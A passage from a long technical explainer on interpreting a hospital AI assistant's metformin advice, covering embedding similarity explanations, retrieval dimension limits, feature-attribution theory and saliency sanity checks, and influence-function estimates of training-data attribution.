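Each coordinate seems to account for half of the match. Now rotate both vectors by 45 degrees. To two decimals, *q* becomes (0.14, 0.99) and *d* becomes (−0.14, 0.99), and the sum is

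−0.02 + 0.98 = 0.96

The score is the same, but the first coordinate now counts slightly against the match. If the engineers rotated every stored vector and every question vector in the same way, an exact search would return the same records in the same order. An engineer who had labelled the first coordinate "kidney function" because it contributed 0.48 would have to withdraw the label, even though the search hadn't changed. Similarity alone therefore doesn't give individual coordinates a fixed meaning.

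Training can still favour some coordinates over others. In Matryoshka training, developers train an encoder so that the first part of each embedding also works as a shorter embedding. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, shortened embeddings this way and note that encoders without such training do worse when their embeddings are cut. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on product search, reports that easy queries needed only 32 numbers and hard ones needed 256. Rotating these embeddings would preserve similarity scores between the full embeddings but spoil the shortened versions. The early coordinates matter more in such a model, but knowing this doesn't explain what they stand for.

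Although people can't read an embedding directly, researchers have reconstructed short texts from their embeddings, in some cases word for word. A hospital that deletes a patient note but keeps its embedding therefore can't assume that the contents are gone. Reconstruction helps the clinician very little, because she already has the record's text from the log and needs the reason for its score.

### Which words made the match?

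Most methods for explaining a model's output estimate how much each part of a single input contributed. A similarity score depends on two inputs, the question and the record, and a word in one affects the score only in combination with the other. For example, "metformin" in the question raises the score only if something in the record corresponds to it. Opitz and colleagues describe two methods for explaining similarity scores, integrated Jacobians and BiLRP. Both produce a table with the question's tokens along one side and the record's tokens along the other, and each cell estimates how much that pair of tokens contributed to the score.

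In the exact version of integrated Jacobians, the cells must add up to the similarity score. In one example with a score of 0.618, the error was 0.001. However, this guarantee requires fine-tuning the encoder, so the hospital would have to replace the one it uses. An approximate version works on an unmodified encoder and was tested by checking that its results correlated with the exact ones. The calculation also takes a lot of computation, because it needs one backward pass through the network for each dimension of both embeddings, or about 2,000 passes for a single pair of 1,000-number embeddings.

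Many different tables add up to 0.618, so a correct total is weaker evidence than it seems. Opitz and colleagues conclude that no current method for explaining similarity is guaranteed to be faithful, and they suggest treating each one as a separate piece of evidence.

Yüksel (2025), in *Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers*, tried a simpler approach on searches of COVID-19 research and financial questions. The method replaces the question with blank tokens, restores it in small steps and adds up each token's effect on the score. It then does the same with the document. For one COVID question, "complications" and the pieces of the word "covid" raised the score, which makes sense. But in the combined results for the 25 best-ranked documents, "complications" was among the words that lowered it. In a question about investing in gold as a hedge against inflation, "against"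 and "inflation" lowered the score.

These results could mean that the encoder failed to capture the main point of the question or that the method was wrong, and the analysis doesn't show which. There is no standard way to measure whether such scores are right, so Yüksel checked a small sample of queries by eye. One result is easier to check. The encoder with further training on the COVID collection gave positive weight to article titles, while the original encoder gave them negative weight, as one would expect because the extra training had placed the title at the start of every document.

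Some systems make the matching itself visible. ColBERT keeps a separate vector for every token. For each token in the question, it finds the most similar token in the record, and then it adds up these best similarities:

score = Σ over question tokens *t* of max over record tokens *s* of (*q*ₜ · *d*ₛ)

Suppose "metformin" matches "metformin" at 0.9, "eGFR" matches "renal" at 0.7 and "28" matches "30" at 0.6. The score is their sum, 2.2, so we can see how much each match contributed without having to estimate it afterwards.

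Token matches are hard to interpret because the encoder has already mixed each token's vector with information from the words around it. The vector at "metformin" in the record may also reflect a "not" three words earlier. Opitz and colleagues warn that this can mislead someone who inspects the matches. *NeoMME* (2026), a paper on a new encoder, notes two practical drawbacks of the design: storage grows with the number of tokens, and scoring takes more computation than a single cosine.

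### Topics and questions with names

A list of matching words leaves the clinician to work out what the match was about. *Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes matches by topic instead. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a network meant to undo superposition by rewriting each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each embedding can use at most 256 of these directions, called features. A language model then reads texts in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description of the feature. The explanation of a match is the list of features that the question and the document share.

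Some aspects of a document, such as its possible uses, may not show up as features of its embedding. Xetrieval therefore uses three small networks to predict, from the document's embedding, the embeddings of a summary, a statement of purpose, and a set of questions and answers about the document. A feature counts as shared if it is active in the question and in the original embedding or any of these predictions.

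The researchers tested the explanations by changing the document's original embedding. Removing the directions of the shared features reduced its similarity to the question on all seven datasets, and by more than removing the same number of features found by an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Keeping only the shared directions raised the similarity. This is better evidence than a plausible explanation alone because it concerns the similarity score itself. But the researchers had chosen the features because both texts activated them, so some drop was to be expected, and the comparison with the ordinary autoencoder is more informative. The test also covers sets of features, so it doesn't show that the description of any one feature is correct, and a language model both wrote and graded the descriptions.

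The researchers' own example, a question about Karl Marx's account of profit, shows a further problem. Xetrieval listed three shared features, but two of them, on surplus value and income distribution, were active only in the predicted embeddings. They were inactive in the decomposition of the document's original embedding, which the search had compared with the question. An explanation of the metformin match could likewise list "drug safety in kidney disease" because of a predicted summary that the search never used. The training texts came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and the researchers say that Xetrieval may need retraining for specialized fields.

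Engineers can also give the coordinates a meaning from the start. In one method that Opitz and colleagues describe, a language model answers a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about each text, and the answers become the embedding:

| | Clinician's question | Current label | Specialist's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it about metformin? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does it mention kidney function? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
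| Does it state a general rule? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is it about a particular patient? | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The note shares three yeses with the clinician's question and the label shares two, so anyone can see why the note would rank higher. The developers tested their version by using it to predict brain scans of people taking in language, and it beat several simpler methods. Opitz and colleagues judge that embeddings of this kind don't yet match ordinary ones, probably because it's hard to find a list of questions that works for all texts. In the hospital, the old label and the current one would get the same answers unless someone had thought to ask whether a label was still in force.

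S3BERT, another method in the survey, is a compromise that reserves parts of an embedding for aspects such as negation or number, and trains each part to match a separate measure of that aspect. "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" get an overall similarity of 0.76. The shared concepts raise the score, and the different numbers lower it. The individual coordinates within each part still have no meaning of their own.

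### Searching by words instead

Lexical search, which is older than embeddings, is the easiest alternative to interpret because it compares the words themselves. Its standard formula, BM25, raises a record's score for each word the record shares with the question, and raises it more for rare words. If the label passage ranks first, the engineers can point to "metformin" and "eGFR" in both texts and give each word's exact share of the score.

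BM25 can also work much better than embedding models. Weller and colleagues showed this with LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short records about people and the things they like. The questions are simple, such as "Who likes apples?", and each has exactly two right answers. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right records into their top 100, while BM25 was close to perfect.

A follow-up test used a version with only 46 records and replaced the things people liked with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". The score of BM25, a lexical search method, dropped by more than 89% and fell below those of most of the embedding models. Qwen3 Embedding, one of these models, dropped by 38.9%. Medical language is full of synonyms, and a clinician who types "kidney function" may need a passage that contains only the term "renal impairment". Many systems combine the results of lexical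 and embedding searches, but then only the lexical part of the score is easy to explain.

### Can the right record be out of reach?

Weller and colleagues built LIMIT to illustrate a mathematical limit. Suppose that for every possible group of *k* records out of *n*, some question should return exactly that group, and that the worst record in the group should beat the best outsider by at least 2γ. Each group then needs its own question vector, and any two of these vectors must be at least 2γ apart. A space with *d* dimensions has room for only so many, so

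*d* ≥ log C(*n*, *k*) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of possible groups. For a million records and γ = 0.1, this requires at least 52 dimensions if *k* is 10 and 3,296 if *k* is 1,000. Common embeddings have around a thousand, so the bound by itself is no obstacle to a hospital search that returns ten passages. It is probably too generous, though. When Weller and colleagues optimized the vectors directly, without any text, 100 records with *k* = 2 needed more than 18 dimensions, and the formula gives only 4.

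*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows that the dimension needed to retrieve any *k* of *n* records with the best possible margin grows only with *k* log(*n*/*k*), so a much larger store needs only a slightly longer embedding. If any margin will do, 2*k* + 1 dimensions are enough, however large the store is. For pairs out of 46 records, that is five dimensions, but the margin their formula guarantees is about 0.00000001, and rounding the stored numbers could eliminate it.

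The number of dimensions also can't explain why the models failed on the small version of LIMIT. Weller and colleagues showed that 12 dimensions suffice for its 46 records, yet models with thousands of dimensions could not solve it.

Wikum and colleagues looked for the cause on 20 datasets. They kept the stored vectors fixed and used the right answers to compute the best question vector they could find for each question. These vectors retrieved at least 95% of the right records on nearly all the datasets, while actual encoders rarely retrieved more than 50% and often retrieved less than 25%. Further training didn't fix this. On BRIGHT, a collection of questions that require reasoning, the larger of their two encoders reached 98.2% on the questions it had trained on and 24.5% on new ones.

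In most of these failures, a suitable question vector existed, but the encoder produced a different one. Wikum and colleagues computed each suitable vector separately, using the known answers, so their result doesn't prove that one encoder could learn to produce them all. They also constructed an artificial task in which a small, perfect encoder exists but a broad class of training methods cannot find it in a reasonable time.

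*The Voronoi Bottleneck* reaches a different conclusion, attributing 40.2% of 500 failed product searches to too few dimensions after a manual review. This evidence is weaker because a person reviewing a failed search can't see whether another question vector would have succeeded. However, the embeddings in this study were shorter, with at most 384 numbers, and product searches may differ from the tasks that Wikum and colleagues used.

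Keeping several vectors for each text helps on some of these tasks. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) constructed a family of tasks in which single vectors, unlike sets of vectors, would have to be exponentially long. On their benchmark, further training improved multi-vector models substantially but single-vector models only marginally. *NeoMME* cautions that results on such constructed tasks do not show that several vectors are always better.

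For a clinician, word order and a missing "not" may matter more than any of this. Opitz and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which retrieval models had to rank documents that differed only by a negation, and most did no better than chance. They also cite a 2023 finding that similarity scores between sentences depended more on shared nouns than on a shared verb. "Start metformin" and "stop metformin" share their only noun, so they could score as similar despite their opposite meanings. Newer encoders may handle this better, but *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) claims that longer embeddings do not remove a limit on telling apart texts whose words have swapped places, such as "stop metformin and continue insulin" and "stop insulin and continue metformin."

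### When similar records crowd each other

An embedding search works because records with similar content have similar vectors, but this also makes the records easy to confuse. Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Meaning*, argue that this makes false recall unavoidable. They borrowed a test from psychology in which people read a list of words like "bed", "rest" and "tired" and later remember seeing "sleep", which was not on the list. They encoded 24 such lists of 15 words and measured how similar each missing word was to the average of its list. They then set a similarity threshold that no unrelated word passed. The missing word passed it for 58.3% of the lists with one encoder, and for 20.8% with another encoder that had its own threshold.

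Their theorem holds because, for a fixed question vector, the score of an average of records is the average of their scores. Suppose the missing word lies within a distance δ of some weighted average of the listed words, and every listed word passes the threshold by a margin *m*. If δ is smaller than *m*, the missing word must pass too.

The proof is simple and sound, but the experiment fits it badly. Ray Barman and colleagues report that δ was smaller than *m* for all 24 lists, so all 24 missing words should have passed the threshold, but only 14 (58.3%) did. The theorem's conditions therefore can't have held for the other ten lists at that threshold. A likely reason is that some of the listed words did not pass either, although the theorem requires them to.

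The strongest version of the claim, that no threshold can accept all the listed words and reject the missing one, holds only if δ is exactly zero. That can't happen when embeddings are scaled to length 1, as most are, because the average of several different vectors of length 1 is always shorter than 1 and so can't equal the missing word's vector. Some threshold might still separate the missing word from the listed ones, although the gap could be too small to be useful.

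They also prove that a growing store eventually loses every record, assuming competing records keep arriving in each record's neighbourhood without end. In their simulation, accuracy barely declined with age when there were no competitors and declined markedly when there were 10,000. But the simulation added more noise to the queries for older records, and they had tuned its rate of decay to match an earlier result of their own. The simulation therefore supports the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size in a real store. They declare a financial interest in the company Dynamis Labs.

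The word-list test checks whether an item is in the store, whereas a search can only return items that are in it. The hospital's search therefore can't return a note that nobody wrote, but it could return a note about a different patient who also takes metformin and has failing kidneys, because the two notes would have very similar vectors. The log would reveal this mistake, since it identifies the record, and the hospital can prevent it by restricting the search to the right patient's file before comparing any vectors. Ray Barman and colleagues accept that such filters can change results considerably.

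In the guideline store, an old metformin label and the current one describe the same drug in much the same words, so their vectors are probably close together. For the search to return only the current label, the engineers have to store each label's date in a separate field and filter by it.

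## What do saliency maps and feature attributions reveal about stored knowledge?

The engineers could also ask which parts of the assistant's input led to the advice, without examining the stores. Feature attribution methods score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. On a scan, the scores form a heat map, or saliency map, and in a text they usually appear as highlighted words. For the metformin advice, a good method would probably highlight "metformin" and "28".

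It would not highlight the rule that connects them. If the rule is in the weights, it isn't part of the input, and these methods only divide the output among parts of the input. (Another family of methods scores training examples instead.)

### Four ways to score an input

Below, *f*(*x*) is the model's output for an input *x*, for example the probability of "stopped". A feature *x*ⱼ is one part of the input, such as a lab value, a pixel or one of the numbers in a token's vector.

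Gradient saliency measures how fast the output changes when someone changes the feature very slightly:

score of feature *j* = ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ

The gradient describes only how the model's output changes very close to the input *x*. If a model advises stopping metformin at every eGFR below 30, a tiny change from 28 does not alter the advice, so the gradient there is zero even though the advice depends entirely on eGFR.

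Integrated gradients gets around this with a baseline *x*′, an input that stands for missing information, such as a black image. It moves from the baseline to the real input in a straight line and averages the gradients along the way:

IGⱼ = (*x*ⱼ − *x*′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ (*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) dα

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's average output when the features in the set *S* have their real values and the others come from baseline data, often the training examples. With *p* features in total,

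φⱼ = Σ over sets *S* without *j* of [ |*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *j*) − *v*(*S*) ]

In other words, one adds the features in every possible order and averages how much the output moves when feature *j* joins.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many variants *z* of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the results. It chooses the weights *w* that minimize

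Σ over variants *z* of π(*z*) × [ *f*(*z*) − *w*₀ − *w* · *z* ]² + a penalty for large weights

where π(*z*) counts variants close to *x* more heavily. The fitted weights are the scores. With text, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the variants typically have some tokens deleted or masked.

The choice of baseline can change the scores substantially. Suppose a model advises stopping metformin when a patient takes it and has an eGFR below 30, and it gives this advice for a patient with an eGFR of 28. If the baseline is someone with an eGFR of 90 who doesn't take metformin, changing either feature alone doesn't change the output, so SHAP gives each a score of 0.5. If the baseline is someone with an eGFR of 90 who does take metformin, eGFR gets a score of 1 and metformin gets 0. Both results are correct because they compare the patient with different people.

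Retrieved text is part of the input, so SHAP scores it. Suppose the input consists of the clinician's question and the label passage. If the weights hold the rule, the question alone produces the right advice, and SHAP gives the question 1 and the passage 0. If they don't, the model needs both, and each gets 0.5. The scores are therefore some evidence of whether the weights hold the rule. But that evidence comes from running the model without the passage, which the engineers could do without SHAP. And when the weights do hold the rule, SHAP attributes their contribution to the question.

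### Two models with the same explanation

Suppose two models take only eGFR as input and output 1 to mean "stop". Model A has learned to advise stopping when eGFR is below 30, while model B has memorized a single patient with an eGFR of 28.

| eGFR | 25 | 28 | 29 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, call a method complete if its scores always add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output on the baseline:

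Σⱼ φⱼ = *f*(*x*) − average of *f* over the baseline

Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete, meaning that their feature scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. With 90 as the baseline, the output goes from 0 to 1 in both models, and only eGFR can account for the change, so any complete method has to give it a score of 1 in both. Using a whole population as the baseline doesn't help much. If 5% of patients are below 30, model A's score drops to 0.95 and model B's stays close to 1, and nobody could infer a rule from that difference.

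Gradient saliency can't distinguish the models either if both outputs are flat right around 28, because both gradients are then zero. LIME can distinguish them if it varies the number. With five equally weighted variants at 24, 26, 28, 30 and 32, the fitted slope is −0.15 for model A and 0 for model B. If LIME only masks the token "28", as it might in a text, it compares the patient's note with a note that has no eGFR and doesn't test either model at 25.

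Testing both models at 25 and 29 settles the matter, because at each value model A still advises stopping and model B doesn't. The score of 1 compares only one patient with one baseline, so it can't establish that a model follows a rule covering many patients.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the problem goes well beyond this example. In their theorem, a user sees the scores for an input and has to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves nearby, for instance that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. They rate the user's decisions as one would rate a medical test. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is there, specificity is the chance of not reporting one that isn't, and both count the worst case over all the models under consideration. The theorem says that

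specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than guessing. A coin flip has 0.5 for each, and always saying yes has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

This holds under three conditions:

1. The method is complete and also linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both requirements.
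2. The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
3. The class of possible models is moderately rich. For each behaviour in question, it must include models that behave this way near the input and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

The proof is short for a single feature. With a baseline of 90, completeness fixes the score of eGFR at *f*(28) − *f*(90). The user's question is about *f* near 28, so we can keep *f* unchanged there and produce any score by changing *f*(90). With several features, we can choose models that depend only on eGFR, and linearity reduces the problem to the single-feature case.

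Suppose model C advises stopping below 30 but, because of garbled training text, also advises it at 90. Model D always advises stopping, whatever the eGFR. In both models, eGFR gets a score of 1 − 1 = 0, yet raising eGFR from 28 to 31 changes the advice in C and not in D. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that a feature has no influence. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

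The theorem is about the worst case. Someone who knows nothing more about the model can't rely on the scores for such questions, even if they are often right. The scores still satisfy completeness, since eGFR accounts for the whole difference between this patient and the baseline in models A and B. The theorem doesn't cover gradients because they are not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients correctly answer questions about sufficiently small changes. If the model is known to be linear, all of these methods recover its behaviour.

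A second result concerns the average case instead of the worst case. For a family of simple curves, *f*(*x*) = *axⁿ* − *x* with a random *a*, the sign of a complete method's score disagrees with the slope at *x* = 1 at least a quarter of the time. The printed result omits the condition that the baseline values average zero. The printed conditions allow *n* = 2 and a single baseline of 0.9, for which the signs disagree only about 1% of the time.

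Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution scores on eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, with ten small networks for each. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to measure how the network behaved. They then checked whether the scores predicted if raising the feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted these about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method worked well on the images.

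Part of this failure comes from how the experiments used each score's sign and size to predict the direction. In a linear model, integrated gradients gives *w* × (*x* − *x*′), so the sign depends both on *w* and on whether the patient's value *x* is above or below the baseline *x*′. With an average patient as the baseline, the sign would be right only about half the time, even for a linear model. A user who took this into account could do better, at least when the model is close to linear. The image experiments also treated each pixel as a separate feature, although doctors don't ask about single pixels.

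### Asking the model directly

Their own remedy is to define the task precisely and then run the model many times. Suppose someone wants to know whether changing a feature by up to δ ever changes the output by ε or more, and the output can't change faster than a slope of *L*. Testing *n* random values never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

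With *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a detection rate of 92%. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels where a watermark might appear, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% requires roughly 20,000 queries.

The metformin rule takes relatively few queries to test because eGFR is a single number. The engineers can insert every whole eGFR value from 1 to 100 into the patient's note, leave the rest unchanged, and see where the advice switches. Those hundred queries would distinguish model A from model B and show whether the model applies the current threshold or the old one. If the model had also memorized the patient by age or diagnosis, the engineers would have to vary those too.

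### Does the map change when the weights do?

Some saliency maps barely depend on what the model has learned, which is a more basic problem than the question of what someone can infer from correctly computed scores.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They computed a map for a trained image classifier, replaced the top layer's weights with random numbers, and computed the map again. They continued layer by layer until no learned weights remained. If the map still looks the same at that point, it can't be evidence of stored knowledge.

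Randomizing layers of the network changed the gradient maps. It also changed the maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to mark broad regions of an image. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, produced nearly the same map regardless of how many layers were random. Its maps also looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects in a picture without using a trained model.

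The second test is closer to the difference between models A and B. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it got more than 95% of them right. Because the shuffled labels had nothing to do with the images, the network could only have memorized the labels. Gradient maps differed substantially between this network and one trained on the correct labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence. The signs of the integrated gradients changed, but the digit remained so visible that Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake the memorizing network's map for a legitimate explanation.

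The same group had earlier reported, in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), that random and trained networks produce similar integrated gradients maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two developers of integrated gradients, replied in *A Note about* that the similarity came from how the group had measured it. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical handwritten digit image are black. With a black baseline, the factor *x*ⱼ − *x*′ⱼ is zero for these pixels, so their score is zero in any network. These shared zeros push the correlation between two maps towards 1. The group had also removed the signs of the scores. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation dropped to zero as the weights became random.

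*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* accounted for this by reporting results with and without signs. (A side calculation in the paper gives integrated gradients half the correct value for a linear model, but a constant factor doesn't affect any ranking.) Sundararajan and Taly didn't claim to have shown that the maps are trustworthy, and they agreed that visualization needed more work. A doctor looks at the map rather than the correlation, so a map that changes only in its signs could still mislead her.

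Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, questioned the test itself. They pointed out that a standard test image often contains one object in the middle, which a good map and a meaningless one would both highlight. They therefore built tasks in which the correct map was known and differed from a meaningless one, such as pairs of pictures where only one picture determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks. For example, when an espresso was next to a baboon and only the espresso determined the label, the map from a trained network highlighted the espresso alone, while the map from a random network highlighted both.

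Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two more problems with the test. First, it favours methods with noisy maps. Even a map of pure noise scores very well, because two noise patterns never resemble each other. Second, randomizing a layer can leave some of the model's behaviour intact. In a network with connections that bypass layers, the scores for 1,000 classes before and after randomizing one layer remained clearly correlated. If the model still behaves much the same, an accurate map shouldn't change much either. In their own test, which blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation beat plain gradients and integrated gradients.

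These objections make the test a poor way to rank methods, but a map that stays the same when every layer is random still fails it. Researchers still use the test with adjustments. *Playing the network backward* (2026), for example, leaves out the similarity measure that Binder and colleagues criticized. Results can vary greatly with the measure used. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which proposes a new classifier for medical images, one type of map had a similarity of 0.963 by one measure after randomization, but its most important tenth of the image overlapped with the original's by only 10.9%, about what chance would produce. New methods can also fail the test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that one of its own variants produced almost identical maps after the last three layers had lost their learned weights.

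### Tests on language models

Most of these results are about images. Recent tests on language models are more relevant to the assistant, and they are mixed.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compared eight attribution methods against random scores on versions of Llama and Mistral with 8 billion and 7 billion weights, respectively. Their test randomly blanks out tokens, using each token's score to set its chance of being kept, and measures how much the model's predictions change. If the scores are good, keeping the high-scoring tokens should preserve the predictions, and removing those tokens should disrupt them.

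An earlier version of this test had a flaw that made random scores look better than most real methods. On a set of film reviews, the test kept an average of 80 tokens with random scores and 18 with integrated gradients, so the model had more text to read with random scores. Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of tokens. All eight methods then beat random scores on average when the test kept the high-scoring tokens. When it removed them, random scores still beat three of the methods on one model and two on the other. Most methods also needed to keep more than half of the input before they had any advantage. Huang and Chan don't know whether the models needed that much context or the methods ranked the most important words in the wrong order.

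Blanking out text creates another problem, because a note with gaps may be unlike anything in the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that scores predict what happens when someone alters the input and that the model was trained on inputs altered in that way. By this standard, masking methods usually fail the second requirement and gradient methods usually fail the first, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and people want to know about a large one.

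*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports a similar test, which deletes the highest-scoring tokens and measures how much less likely the correct next word becomes. In most settings, some scores calculated without using the correct word did as well as integrated gradients, or better. High scores may therefore partly mark tokens that matter for whatever word comes next. In the metformin sentence, "28" could score highly whether the model went on to write "stopped" or "continued".

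One way to make the question more specific is to explain the difference between two answers. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, divide the gap between the score of a wrong token and that of a right one:

Δ = *z*(wrong token) − *z*(right token)

If the assistant had wrongly advised continuing metformin, this method would show which words favoured "continued" over "stopped". The researchers applied it to 926 failures of small Qwen models on four standard benchmarks, including maths, coding and long tasks for agents. For each failure, they first had to find the token where the answer went wrong and a replacement that would lead the model to the right answer. They found such a pair for 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. Their rule for accepting a pair was deliberately strict, so a looser one would cover more cases. Even where they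 found a pair, they conclude that the method's scores are informative for only some failures.

Attribution can also be applied to a model's internal features instead of its input words, which comes closer to stored knowledge. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 features, then changed each feature to measure its real effect. The sizes of the SHAP scores and the real effects had a correlation of only about 0.26 to 0.28, and their directions had no significant correlation.

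### When methods disagree

Two attribution methods applied to the same answer often give different explanations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, which found median rank correlations below 0.5. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) used LIME and a version of integrated gradients to rank the same sets of explanations for 10,880 commonsense questions. The two methods agreed on the top explanation only about a fifth of the time.

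The two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. For model A, the gradient of eGFR is 0 because a small change at 28 has no effect on the output, while its integrated gradient is 1 because the change from 90 to 28 does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that a disagreement is informative only if the two methods use the same baseline, the same kinds of altered input and the same definition of the output. However, a clinician who sees one explanation highlight "28" and another highlight "type 2 diabetes" cannot know what each one measures unless the engineers tell her. If the engineers pick whichever explanation looks most sensible, it will tend to match what she already believes about metformin.

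### Finding an input that should not matter

Attribution is more useful for finding things in the input that the model should have ignored. An X-ray may have a marker that identifies the hospital. If one hospital treats sicker patients, a model can learn to predict disease partly from that hospital's marker. If a saliency map highlights the marker, engineers can test whether the model relies on it by covering the marker and running the model again.

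They should also paste the marker onto scans of healthy patients. Suppose the model predicts disease whenever it detects a shadow on the lung or the marker. On a scan with both, covering the marker doesn't change the prediction because the shadow is enough, while SHAP gives each of them half the credit. Only the healthy scan with the marker added would show the mistake directly, because the model would predict disease from the marker alone.

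A model may rely on an X-ray watermark even if the saliency map doesn't highlight it. Bilodeau and colleagues use the watermark as an example of the questions their theorem covers, so a low score from SHAP or integrated gradients doesn't guarantee that the model ignores it. If the watermark is a known risk, engineers should test whether it affects the model's output, whatever the map shows.

The hospital's assistant could have a similar fault. It might advise stopping metformin for any patient whose note is headed "Kidney Clinic". If the heading gets a high score, the engineers can test this by leaving it in place and raising the eGFR from 28 to 80. If the assistant still recommends stopping because of poor kidney function, it was relying on the heading rather than the lab result.

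## Can an answer be traced to the training documents behind it?

If the hospital's model holds the metformin rule in its weights, it learned the rule from its training text. Training data attribution is the attempt to identify the training examples responsible for an output. Here, the hospital would like to know whether the model learned the rule from the current drug label or from one that predates the 2016 change.

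### Training again without the document

The most direct test is to take a document out of the training data, train the model again from scratch and ask the same question. Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining. They usually measure the difference with the loss, *L* = −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the answer:

effect of document *d* = *L*(answer, trained without *d*) − *L*(answer, trained with *d*)

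Suppose the model gives "stopped" a probability of 84%, for a loss of 0.17. If training without the current label lowered the probability to 80%, the loss would rise to 0.22. The label's effect would then be 0.05, and the positive sign means the label supported the answer.

Testing every document this way is infeasible because each one needs its own training run. Even checking a limited set of attributions takes a lot of computing time. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, reports that validating its attributions by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor).

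The result is also noisy. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the documents, so two models trained on identical text can differ a little. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that leave-one-out effects are highly sensitive to this variation and can miss the combined effect of a group of documents. Missing group effects is a serious problem for drug labels, because many companies sell metformin under labels with much the same text. Removing one label would probably change almost nothing, even if the labels together taught the model the rule.

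### Estimating the effect from gradients

Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. Instead of removing the document, one works out what would happen if it counted slightly less:

1. Training looks for the weights θ that minimize the average loss over *n* documents. Add an extra term, ε × *L*(*d*), for the document in question. With ε = 0 nothing changes, and with ε = −1/*n* the document drops out.
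2. At a minimum, the slope of the total loss is zero. If ε changes a little, the weights have to move to keep it at zero, and calculus gives the direction and speed: *d*θ/*d*ε = −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*d*).
3. Multiplying this by the gradient of the loss on the answer shows how the answer changes. Setting ε to −1/*n* gives the estimate.

influence of *d* on query *q* ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ × *H*⁻¹ × ∇*L*(*d*)

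The query gradient, ∇*L*(*q*), describes how the loss on the answer would respond to a small change in each weight. The training gradient, ∇*L*(*d*), does the same for the document. If the two point in similar directions, a change that helps the model predict the document also makes the answer more probable. The Hessian, *H*, is a table of how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Where it curves sharply, one document can't move the weights far, because that would raise the loss on the other documents. Multiplying by the inverse, *H*⁻¹, therefore reduces the contribution of these directions relative to flat ones.

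A model with a single weight is enough to try this out. Let the weight be the model's guess at the eGFR threshold, and let each document's loss be half the squared difference between the guess and the number in the document. Three documents give 30 and an outdated one gives 60, so training settles on the average, 37.5. If the query is the correct answer, 30, the query gradient is 7.5, the Hessian is 1 and the outdated document's gradient is −22.5. The estimated influence is

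¼ × 7.5 × 1 × (−22.5) = −42.2

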